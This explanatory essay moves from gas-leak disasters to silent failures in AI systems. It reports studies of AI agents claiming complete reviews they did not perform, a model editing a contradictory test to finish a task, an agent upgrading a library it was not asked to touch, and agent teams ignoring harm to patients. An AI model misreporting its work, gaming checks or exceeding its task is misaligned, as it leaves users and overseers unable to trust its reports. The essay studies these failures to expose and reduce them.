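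### When people smell gas and nothing happens

People in Jackson, Mississippi, did smell the gas. The NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas-Fueled Home Explosions and Fires* (2026) describes two houses less than a mile apart that exploded three days apart in January 2024. Atmos had found the leaks near both houses at least eight weeks earlier during routine surveys and graded them nonhazardous. Its procedures allowed up to 15 months to repair the leak near the first house, on Bristol Boulevard, and 36 months for the one near the second, on Shalimar Drive.

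Three days after the survey on Bristol Boulevard, the homeowner smelled gas and called the company. A technician came, found the leak his colleague had already marked, and left its grade unchanged. He told the homeowner it was safe but that he could call again if he felt he needed to. The homeowner believed the company, and although he and his wife kept smelling gas for about two months, they didn't call again. On January 24 the explosion woke him up and killed his wife.

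Other people noticed the smell. A woman in a nearby house without gas service avoided the parts of her home where it was strongest, and some of her holiday guests smelled it too. On Shalimar Drive, a man who smelled gas two weeks before the second explosion "didn't think much of it." The NTSB found at least five people on the two streets who had smelled gas and didn't know they needed to report it immediately.

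The company's grades were consistent with its own procedures when technicians assigned them, but the ground then changed. Jackson stands on clay that shrinks when dry and swells when wet. A severe drought ended in heavy rain that January, and the clay's movement over time had partly pulled the gas pipes out of their couplings. Wet soil also changes the path of leaking gas. When Atmos later rechecked 228 leaks it had given the least serious grade, 34 (about 15 percent) belonged in a higher one. Five were hazardous enough to need immediate repair.

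Atmos already had a rule in Kansas that might have caught this. Technicians there had to check leaks of the same grade as the one on Bristol Boulevard every week during droughts, floods and other bad soil conditions. In Mississippi, they had to recheck such leaks only every six months. The NTSB recommended weekly checks in such conditions everywhere the company operates, including for the lowest grade of leak.

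More calls might also have helped. An Atmos manager told the NTSB that the company often repaired a leak sooner when it got repeated complaints about it. The NTSB concluded that Atmos would likely have fixed both leaks in time if residents had known to report the smell every time they noticed it. That conclusion rests on one manager's account of a general practice, so it is hard to know how much difference more calls would have made. But the residents had no way of knowing that a second call could speed up a repair, and the technician's reassurance gave the couple on Bristol Boulevard a good reason not to make one.

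Atmos tried to teach people how to respond to a suspected leak, using leaflets in bills, television advertisements and social media. The right response is to leave first and then call. In 2022 Atmos surveyed 1,000 people in its service areas about what they would do.

| Response to a suspected gas leak | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Leave, then call 911 or the gas company | 62% |
| Call first, then leave | 24% |
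| Call, but stay until help arrives | 12% |
| Leave and do nothing else | 1% |

Almost everyone surveyed said they would call someone, but in Jackson several people smelled gas and called no one. Survey respondents know from the question that there may be a gas leak, whereas someone who notices a faint smell in the yard has to work that out alone, and most people don't want to make a fuss over nothing. People may be even less willing to act at work, where leaving means walking out on a job. Before an explosion killed seven people at a candy factory in West Reading, Pennsylvania, in March 2023, several employees smelled gas and stayed in the building. Some asked their managers what to do, but the managers didn't know either.

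Even a prompt report to the right people may not be enough. At about 5 a.m. on December 2, 2024, a construction superintendent in Avondale, Louisiana, called the gas company, Atmos, to say that a cement truck had run over a gas valve and that he could hear hissing and smell a strong odor. He then called 911. Firefighters and police blocked nearby intersections, and an experienced Atmos technician arrived at about 5:35. According to the NTSB's *Atmos Energy Corporation Natural Gas–Fueled Home Explosion* (2026), the technician tested the storm drains and the ground near the leak, found no gas, and decided there was no threat to life or property at the time.

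The technician hadn't tested the sewers, although the company's procedures required it. He later said that he couldn't find a manhole when he arrived and planned to check after writing down the truck driver's details for billing. The nearest manhole was about 45 feet from the valve. Gas was entering an uncapped sewer pipe eight inches from the break and traveling to a house about 340 feet away, which had no gas service of its own. The house exploded at 6:26, killing one person and injuring five. The smell had worked almost perfectly as a warning that there was a leak, but the technician needed to test the sewers with his instrument to find out where the gas was going.

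### Do gas alarms solve the problem?

The NTSB's preferred remedy is a gas alarm in every building that a leak could reach. An alarm detects the gas itself, so it still works when soil has stripped out the odorant. It doesn't get used to the gas as a nose does, and it can wake people. It also reduces doubt about what a faint smell means.

The NTSB has recommended gas alarms for nearly 50 years. It concluded that alarms would have alerted the residents in South Jordan, could have alerted the couple on Bristol Boulevard, and likely would have prevented or reduced the harm in Dallas and West Reading. In 2025 it asked all 50 states to require them, and it reported that 43 had not replied by March 2026.

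The case for alarms is strong, but it rests on judgments about buildings that had none, so it can't show how often alarms fail once people have lived with them for ten years. An alarm also covers only the place where it is installed, whereas an odorant can reach anyone the gas reaches, if it isn't lost along the way. The two methods fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to have both.

People may remove an alarm that goes off for no reason. The house that exploded in 2006 once had a gas detector that could shut off the supply automatically. The gas supplier installed it in 1996 because state law required one, but the state dropped the requirement soon afterwards. The detector shut off the gas at least once without good cause. Anderson and Petersen think someone probably removed it when the house was remodeled in 2005. The record doesn't prove that the false alarm was the reason, but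 an owner might not want to keep a device that turns off the heating for nothing.

A more elaborate alarm failed at Watson Grinding, a Houston company that coated metal parts using propylene, a flammable gas with a noticeable smell of its own. After a propylene explosion injured two workers there in 2008, the company rebuilt the workshop and installed gas detectors in six of its coating booths. If a detector found a dangerous level of gas, the system was designed to sound a siren, play a spoken order to evacuate, start an exhaust fan, and close the valve at the storage tank. Staff also checked for leaks by smell.

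On the night of January 23, 2020, a worn and badly fitted hose came loose in one of the booths. Nobody had closed the manual valve at the tank that evening, because the supervisor felt that closing it every night slowed the next morning's start. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Propylene Release and Explosion at Watson Grinding* (2023) found that the detection system was out of service. Some years earlier, the company had disconnected it from the computer that controlled the siren, fan and valves.

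Contractors who calibrated the gas sensors reported the missing connection to the company in writing in 2013, 2016 and 2019. The engineer who had designed the system also found it dismantled in 2016 and recommended a safety assessment, which the company didn't carry out. Managers discussed the problem again two weeks before the explosion.

That left smell as the last warning. Just before 4 a.m., a maintenance technician who had come in early to use the company gym noticed the odor of propylene. He and a colleague walked to the workshop, where the smell was strong and they heard loud hissing. They then went back to exercising. At 4:04 the technician texted the coating supervisor that gas seemed to be leaking, and at 4:07 he called the plant manager. Neither told him to evacuate, and nobody called the fire department. At 4:19 the supervisor texted the booth operators not to start up yet. About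 five minutes later, one of the operators went into the building and probably turned on the lights. The explosion killed him and the technician, and a neighbor died of his injuries two weeks later.

The CSB concluded that a working detection system would likely have prevented the dangerous buildup of gas. The company had no program for testing the system as a whole, and even a correctly calibrated sensor was useless if its signal didn't reach the siren. Exposing a sensor to test gas and waiting for the siren would have revealed the fault within minutes.

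## How often do AI systems fail without showing it?

Researchers can't directly count failures that nobody finds, so they study silent failures in two indirect ways. Some give AI systems tasks with known answers, which exposes most of the failures in the test but can't show how often ordinary work goes wrong. Others study systems in real use, but the records include only the failures that somebody eventually noticed.

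Counts of failures found in real use can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose one company's system fails silently 100 times in a month and the company finds 10 of those failures, while a competitor's system fails silently 20 times and the competitor finds them all. The competitor would report twice as many failures, even though its system had a fifth as many.

Planting errors in a document gives a rough estimate of how many real errors a reviewer missed. If the reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors, along with 40 real ones, the document probably had about 50 real errors and the reviewer missed about 10. This assumes the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Silent failures tend to be harder to find, so the true number of real errors is probably higher.

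### Rare errors behind high scores

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

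The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. They reached 100 percent when they only had to succeed at least once in several tries, so they were capable of doing the tasks. But when they had to be right on every try and on all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

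A user who tries out a model before relying on it will often miss errors this rare. If a model is wrong 3 percent of the time and its errors are independent, ten trial questions will all come back correct about 74 percent of the time. The user might then ask 100 more questions and get three wrong answers that look just like the right ones. A user who looks at the picture can count the mugs, but one who relies on the model instead of looking has no reason to doubt "3" when the answer is 4.

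Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they preferred failures that would look absurd. Their figures therefore don't measure how often models get everyday questions wrong. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, so people who use models only for text should see fewer errors of this kind.

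The same inconsistency can appear on harder tasks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared two OpenAI models on 25 solvable problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs. Their first-run scores had overlapping margins of error, so a buyer who saw only those scores might have thought the models were equally dependable.

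### Why fluent answers hide mistakes

People often notice that a colleague is struggling before they find any mistake in the work. The colleague hesitates, asks a lot of questions, misses a deadline or hands in something vague. These signs are useful because most people find it hard to write clearly and in detail about something they don't understand.

A language model's mistakes come in the same fluent prose as its correct answers, so readers can't tell them apart by the writing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found assertive answers can seem more factual even when they aren't. Training on people's ratings may therefore reward confident guesses.

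*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that keep building on their own code, found that session length did not separate passing from failing work. Failing agents rarely used all their time. They stopped when they judged the work complete, usually after the public tests or their own tests passed.

A model's strengths can also mislead people about its weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues' results show that we can't safely assume a model that proves difficult theorems can also count coffee mugs, even though a person who could do the first could almost certainly do the second.

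### Agents that report work they didn't do

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents are truthful about how much of a task they have done. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough to fit in each model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents to lie and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

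The researchers then compared each agent's report with a record of every file it had opened. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs.

An agent that skips files during a review can avoid failing silently by saying so. But in 80.4 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the skipped files. This share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. About 55 percent of all runs, complete and incomplete, ended in a misleading report.

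Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, which let them check whether the skipped files mattered.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

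The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their reports were less dangerous than the false ones because the reader knew to check again. The agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file, and readers of their reports had no warning.

In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required agents to hand parts of the work to other agents. More of the reviews then covered every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model, still came with a misleading report. In the two model families tested, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose a gap.

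Smyth and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be the cause, because claiming to have finished a long and tedious job takes much less work than finishing it. They didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. OpenAI said it had reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6 percent of incomplete reviews.

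The rates would probably be lower on simpler work. Smyth and colleagues made their review jobs large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because smaller jobs did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

In a much smaller experiment, *Truthgate* (2026) found no hidden failures in 36 runs. It gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, coding tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the others. Some instructions asked the model to say if the tests couldn't all pass, while others pressured it by warning that an unfinished task would block a release. The result suggests that the true rate of hidden failures in this setup is below about 8 percent.

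*Truthgate* also shows how researchers can overcount lies. In nine runs, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the task done. This looks like cheating in a log of its actions, but the model disclosed the edit in its report every time. Smyth and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the record of files with what the agent told the user.

### Code that hides its own errors

Sometimes the failure is in the code that an agent writes. Suppose a program needs today's exchange rate, but the service that supplies it is down. If the program stops with an error message, the failure is conspicuous. But a programmer or an agent can also write code that catches the error and uses a rate of 1 instead. The program then keeps running and produces wrong prices without warning the user.

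This is the opposite of fail-stop design. It can also score well in training, because a program that never crashes may pass tests that a stricter program fails.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes code that skipped a step without raising an error. An agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes, lookup structures that speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code returned before the step that ensured the indexes existed. A missing index usually slows a database without making its results wrong, so the owner might not notice until the table had grown large.

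In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3 percent) overstated success. Some agents inferred too much from a narrow test. One assured the user that a program should start normally, although its test had not run the program's actual services. The percentage covers only the unfaithful claims that the researchers identified, so it doesn't measure how often agents make them.

An agent can also break something outside its task. In one *Multi-step SWE* task, a GPT-6 Astra run upgraded a software library from version 2.0 to 5.1 without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. Another run made the same upgrade, but it noticed the difference and undid the change because it compared the new behavior with the original application's rather than with its own expectations.

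Errors like these are hard to count because they appear only under particular conditions. A test that never creates a table with the wrong kind of key will pass the faulty code every time. An independent check can at least show that submitting work is weak evidence that an agent has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running such systems, cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44 percent. The book treats this result as an indication rather than a general failure rate because it comes from one author and a limited set of tasks.

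The same book advises developers to watch for tools that fail but return a plausible success message. Even a perfectly honest agent may repeat the false message.

### Declines that Anthropic's tests missed

A company can also run a model badly without noticing. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes how three separate bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

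The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. A user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

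The second bug came from a misconfiguration on August 25. A language model chooses each *token*, or small piece of text, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third bug, introduced at about the same time, did nearly the reverse. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes dropped the most probable one. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid this deeper fault. They removed the workaround on August 26 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The fault was very hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning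 on debugging tools could change the result.

Anthropic fixed the second bug on September 2, after 8 days, and the routing error on September 4, after 30 days. The third bug lasted until September 4 in one model and September 12 in another. The second bug may have been fixed faster because stray Chinese characters are easy to notice and describe, but Anthropic was investigating all three problems together, and one incident can't prove this. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters before new software goes live, which is far easier to write than a test for answers that are slightly worse than usual.

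Anthropic's existing tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because the tests weren't sensitive enough to small declines. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of 500 test questions right. Chance alone moves its score by about 1.8 percentage points from one test to the next. If a bug ruins 0.8 percent of the answers, the score falls by only about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic also didn't run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing error occurred.

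Complaints from users rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with recent changes to its systems and did not immediately suspect the traffic change. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on September 12, ten minutes before announcing that it had dealt with every known cause.

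Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought these plans relied too much on testing the whole model and was surprised by the apparent lack of tests for individual parts. Hearn had a good point, because a direct check that the most probable token stays on the list would detect a missing token however well the model recovers from losing it.

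In 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code. One of them, introduced on April 16, was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3 percent drop. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

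OpenAI also investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that the company released a new way for users to send feedback and moved all its staff to the setup that customers used. Anthropic promised to do something similar after its 2026 problems. Employees who use a different version of a product can't notice faults that occur only in the public one.

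These accounts exist because enough people complained and the companies chose to publish what they found. A decline that affected fewer people, or people who couldn't judge the answers, might never have led to an investigation. The 16 percent figure counts requests that went to the wrong servers, and nobody knows how many of those requests got noticeably worse answers.

### Problems that agents notice but don't raise

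In Jackson, several people smelled gas and didn't report it. Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In each team, a manager gave each of eight programmers one part of the job.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the 27 cases needed to reach 95 percent would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

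Programs written by teams of agents usually missed more sepsis cases than programs written by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The difference was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

The result was almost the opposite on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to attract readers while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer who has tested a model alone, or a team on one task, can't assume that a team will be safe on a different task.

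To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, whether any had noticed that the program would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. When agents in a team did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency.

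Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the analysis is correlational. The model that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

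A group chat and several kinds of review didn't reliably help, even when agents were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought teams close to the single agent's results on both tasks, except that Opus 4.6 teams still trailed by 8 points on the news task.

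The specification alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. It seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the work, whereas the safety lead made it more likely that someone would check the work as a whole.

All five models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. But adding a safety lead also helped outside programming. When teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, adding an independent ethics lead raised their ethics scores above a single agent's.

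## Can an AI system signal that it is out of its depth?

A model that gets a birthday wrong usually has no incentive to hide the mistake, so developers can try to make such failures conspicuous by getting the model to express doubt. It can state how confident it is or decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. Developers can also run separate software that monitors incoming questions or images and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble the model's training data.

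### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Say a model answers 200 questions and states 90 percent confidence in half its answers and 60 percent in the rest. If it is calibrated, about 90 answers in the first half and 60 in the second will be right. If only 70 in the first half are right, the model is overconfident, and a user who checks only the 60 percent answers will miss 30 errors instead of about 10.

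Calibration alone doesn't make a useful warning. A model that answers 150 of 200 questions correctly could give its confidence as 75 percent every time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the user couldn't tell which 50 answers were wrong. The confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Training can worsen a model's calibration without changing what it knows. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared four families of small open models before and after developers trained them to produce answers that graders prefer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four families, by about 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the models' probabilities with a single adjustable number removed nearly all of the difference.

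### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three tries, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. A model learns grammar well because its patterns recur, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

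Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know," but most tests give no points for that. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, though it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so models continue to guess.

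*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

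A buyer who looked only at the usual accuracy score would choose o4-mini, which gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini lost few correct answers by declining to answer. When it had to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more were right.

### Penalizing wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model the rule in advance. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the tester picks. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

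*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

With a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With *t* = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the same model would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer. The threshold can thus be set higher where mistakes do more harm. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit.

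Some human exams have long subtracted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same, because developers can easily ignore a separate test for made-up facts. They concede that real users rarely specify how confident a model should be before answering. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly in a test would still have to judge how cautious to be with an ordinary question.

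### How well do models abstain?

One current benchmark for abstention is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. A year later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy.

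Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers but had a net score of only 46. The published scores imply roughly this breakdown:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Per 100 questions, Gemini gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable is the better choice for someone who will check every answer anyway.

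A model can sometimes become more cautious and still give almost as many right answers. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55 percent of questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. But the net score (right minus wrong) rose from 16 to 33, so wrong answers must have fallen from about 40 percent to 22 percent. Newer models aren't always more cautious, though. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, with more right answers, more wrong answers and a slightly lower net score.

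Many models are still too confident when wrong answers are heavily penalized. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

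Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the wording and not to how bad a mistake would be, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is taking into account how likely it is to be right.

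These models also withheld far too many answers. At a threshold of 0.5, they answered only about 7 questions in 100 and got about 6 right. Moon compared this with outside software that had the model estimate the chance that its answer was right, corrected the estimate using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the corrected estimate exceeded the threshold. The software released about 46 answers in 100, of which about 33 were right. The comparison somewhat favors the software because Moon corrected the estimates with questions from the same test.

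So the models had useful information about their own reliability that they weren't acting on. Larger models seem to make more use of it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence affected whether it abstained about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77 percent.

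### Can training make abstention reliable?

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which the training had not included, the model answered only 1 percent of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words," it answered more than 93 percent. Users often ask for short answers, and in this test such a request removed most of the abstentions that serve as a warning.

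The result comes from one training method on a small model, and Moon got better results with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also warn that retraining a model to admit ignorance can make it too cautious and may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Their method does not retrain the model. It uses questions with known answers to choose a confidence cutoff, and it has statistical guarantees about how often the system will answer and how often its answers will be right.

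Such guarantees depend on future questions resembling the ones used to set the cutoff. In Moon's experiments, a cutoff tuned on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, let through 29 percent of answers on another collection, PopQA, at a threshold of 0.75. The system then scored worse than if it had never answered. A cutoff tuned on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

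Engineers can also test directly whether the inputs have changed. In an early study of this approach, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested several ways of comparing a batch of new images with familiar ones. The best one overall worked like this:

1. Run every image through the classifier already in use. If it sorts images into ten categories, it turns each image into ten probabilities.
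2. For each category, compare the probabilities for the new images with those for the familiar ones. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 20 percent of familiar images get a "cat" probability below 0.1 but 50 percent of new images do, the gap at that point is 30 percentage points.
3. Raise an alarm if any gap is too large to be a plausible accident. Ten comparisons give ten chances of a false alarm, so each one has to meet a stricter standard, a probability below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

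Rabanser and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and small photographs. Among other changes, they added noise, rotated the images or removed examples of one category. How often the method raised an alarm depended on the size of the change and the number of new images.

| Size of the change | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
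| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

If a hospital replaced its scanner, the new images might differ slightly from those in its AI system's training data. At 50 scans a day, collecting 1,000 images would take 20 days, and doctors would be relying on the system's results the whole time. Even then, if medical scans behaved like the images in the study, there would be a 60 percent chance of no alarm.

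The method also raises alarms about harmless changes. In one experiment, the familiar images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The test even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. An alarm therefore means only that the inputs have changed, so someone still has to check whether the system is making more mistakes.

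Rabanser and colleagues suggested using a second classifier to pick out the new images that look least like the old ones. A person labels those images, and engineers check the system's answers against the labels. This took only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images, but it needs someone who knows the right answers.

The same approach is harder to use with a chatbot. The test compares whole batches, so it can't be used to warn a user that a particular question is unfamiliar. People also bring new topics to a chatbot every day, so an alarm triggered by any change in the questions might go off almost constantly. The alarm seems more useful as a sign that engineers should recheck a confidence cutoff, which may no longer mean what it did when they set it.

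### When the warning fails with the model

Most of these warnings come from the system they are supposed to check. The best detector in *Failing Loudly* relies on the classifier's own probabilities, so it can't distinguish a strange image from an ordinary one if the classifier gives both the same probabilities. Likewise, a model that has learned a popular myth from thousands of web pages will repeat it with high confidence. The stall warning on Air France flight 447 failed in a similar way, because the stall itself took away the airflow its sensors needed.

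A warning can be much weaker than it looks if it tends to fail when the model does, which engineers call *correlated failure*. For example, if a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its warning fails 20 percent of the time, about 2 wrong answers in 100 will get through without a warning, provided the two fail independently. If whatever makes the model wrong also disables the warning half the time, at least 5 will.

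The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives an idea of how often this happens. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, and then asked the same model whether the two answers were consistent. If they weren't, the system abstained. The published scores imply these changes when the models weren't told a scoring rule:

| Model | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
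| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed it, as did about two-thirds of Claude's. In these cases, the model classified its wrong answer as consistent with its other attempt. A user who knew about the check would have had more reason to trust these wrong answers, and asking the model a third time might not have helped.

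The usual reply is that the checker should be independent of the model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested a partly independent checker using Qwen3-14B, an open model. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge whether an answer was right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 trivia questions. They then compared this checker with a filter based on the original model's confidence.

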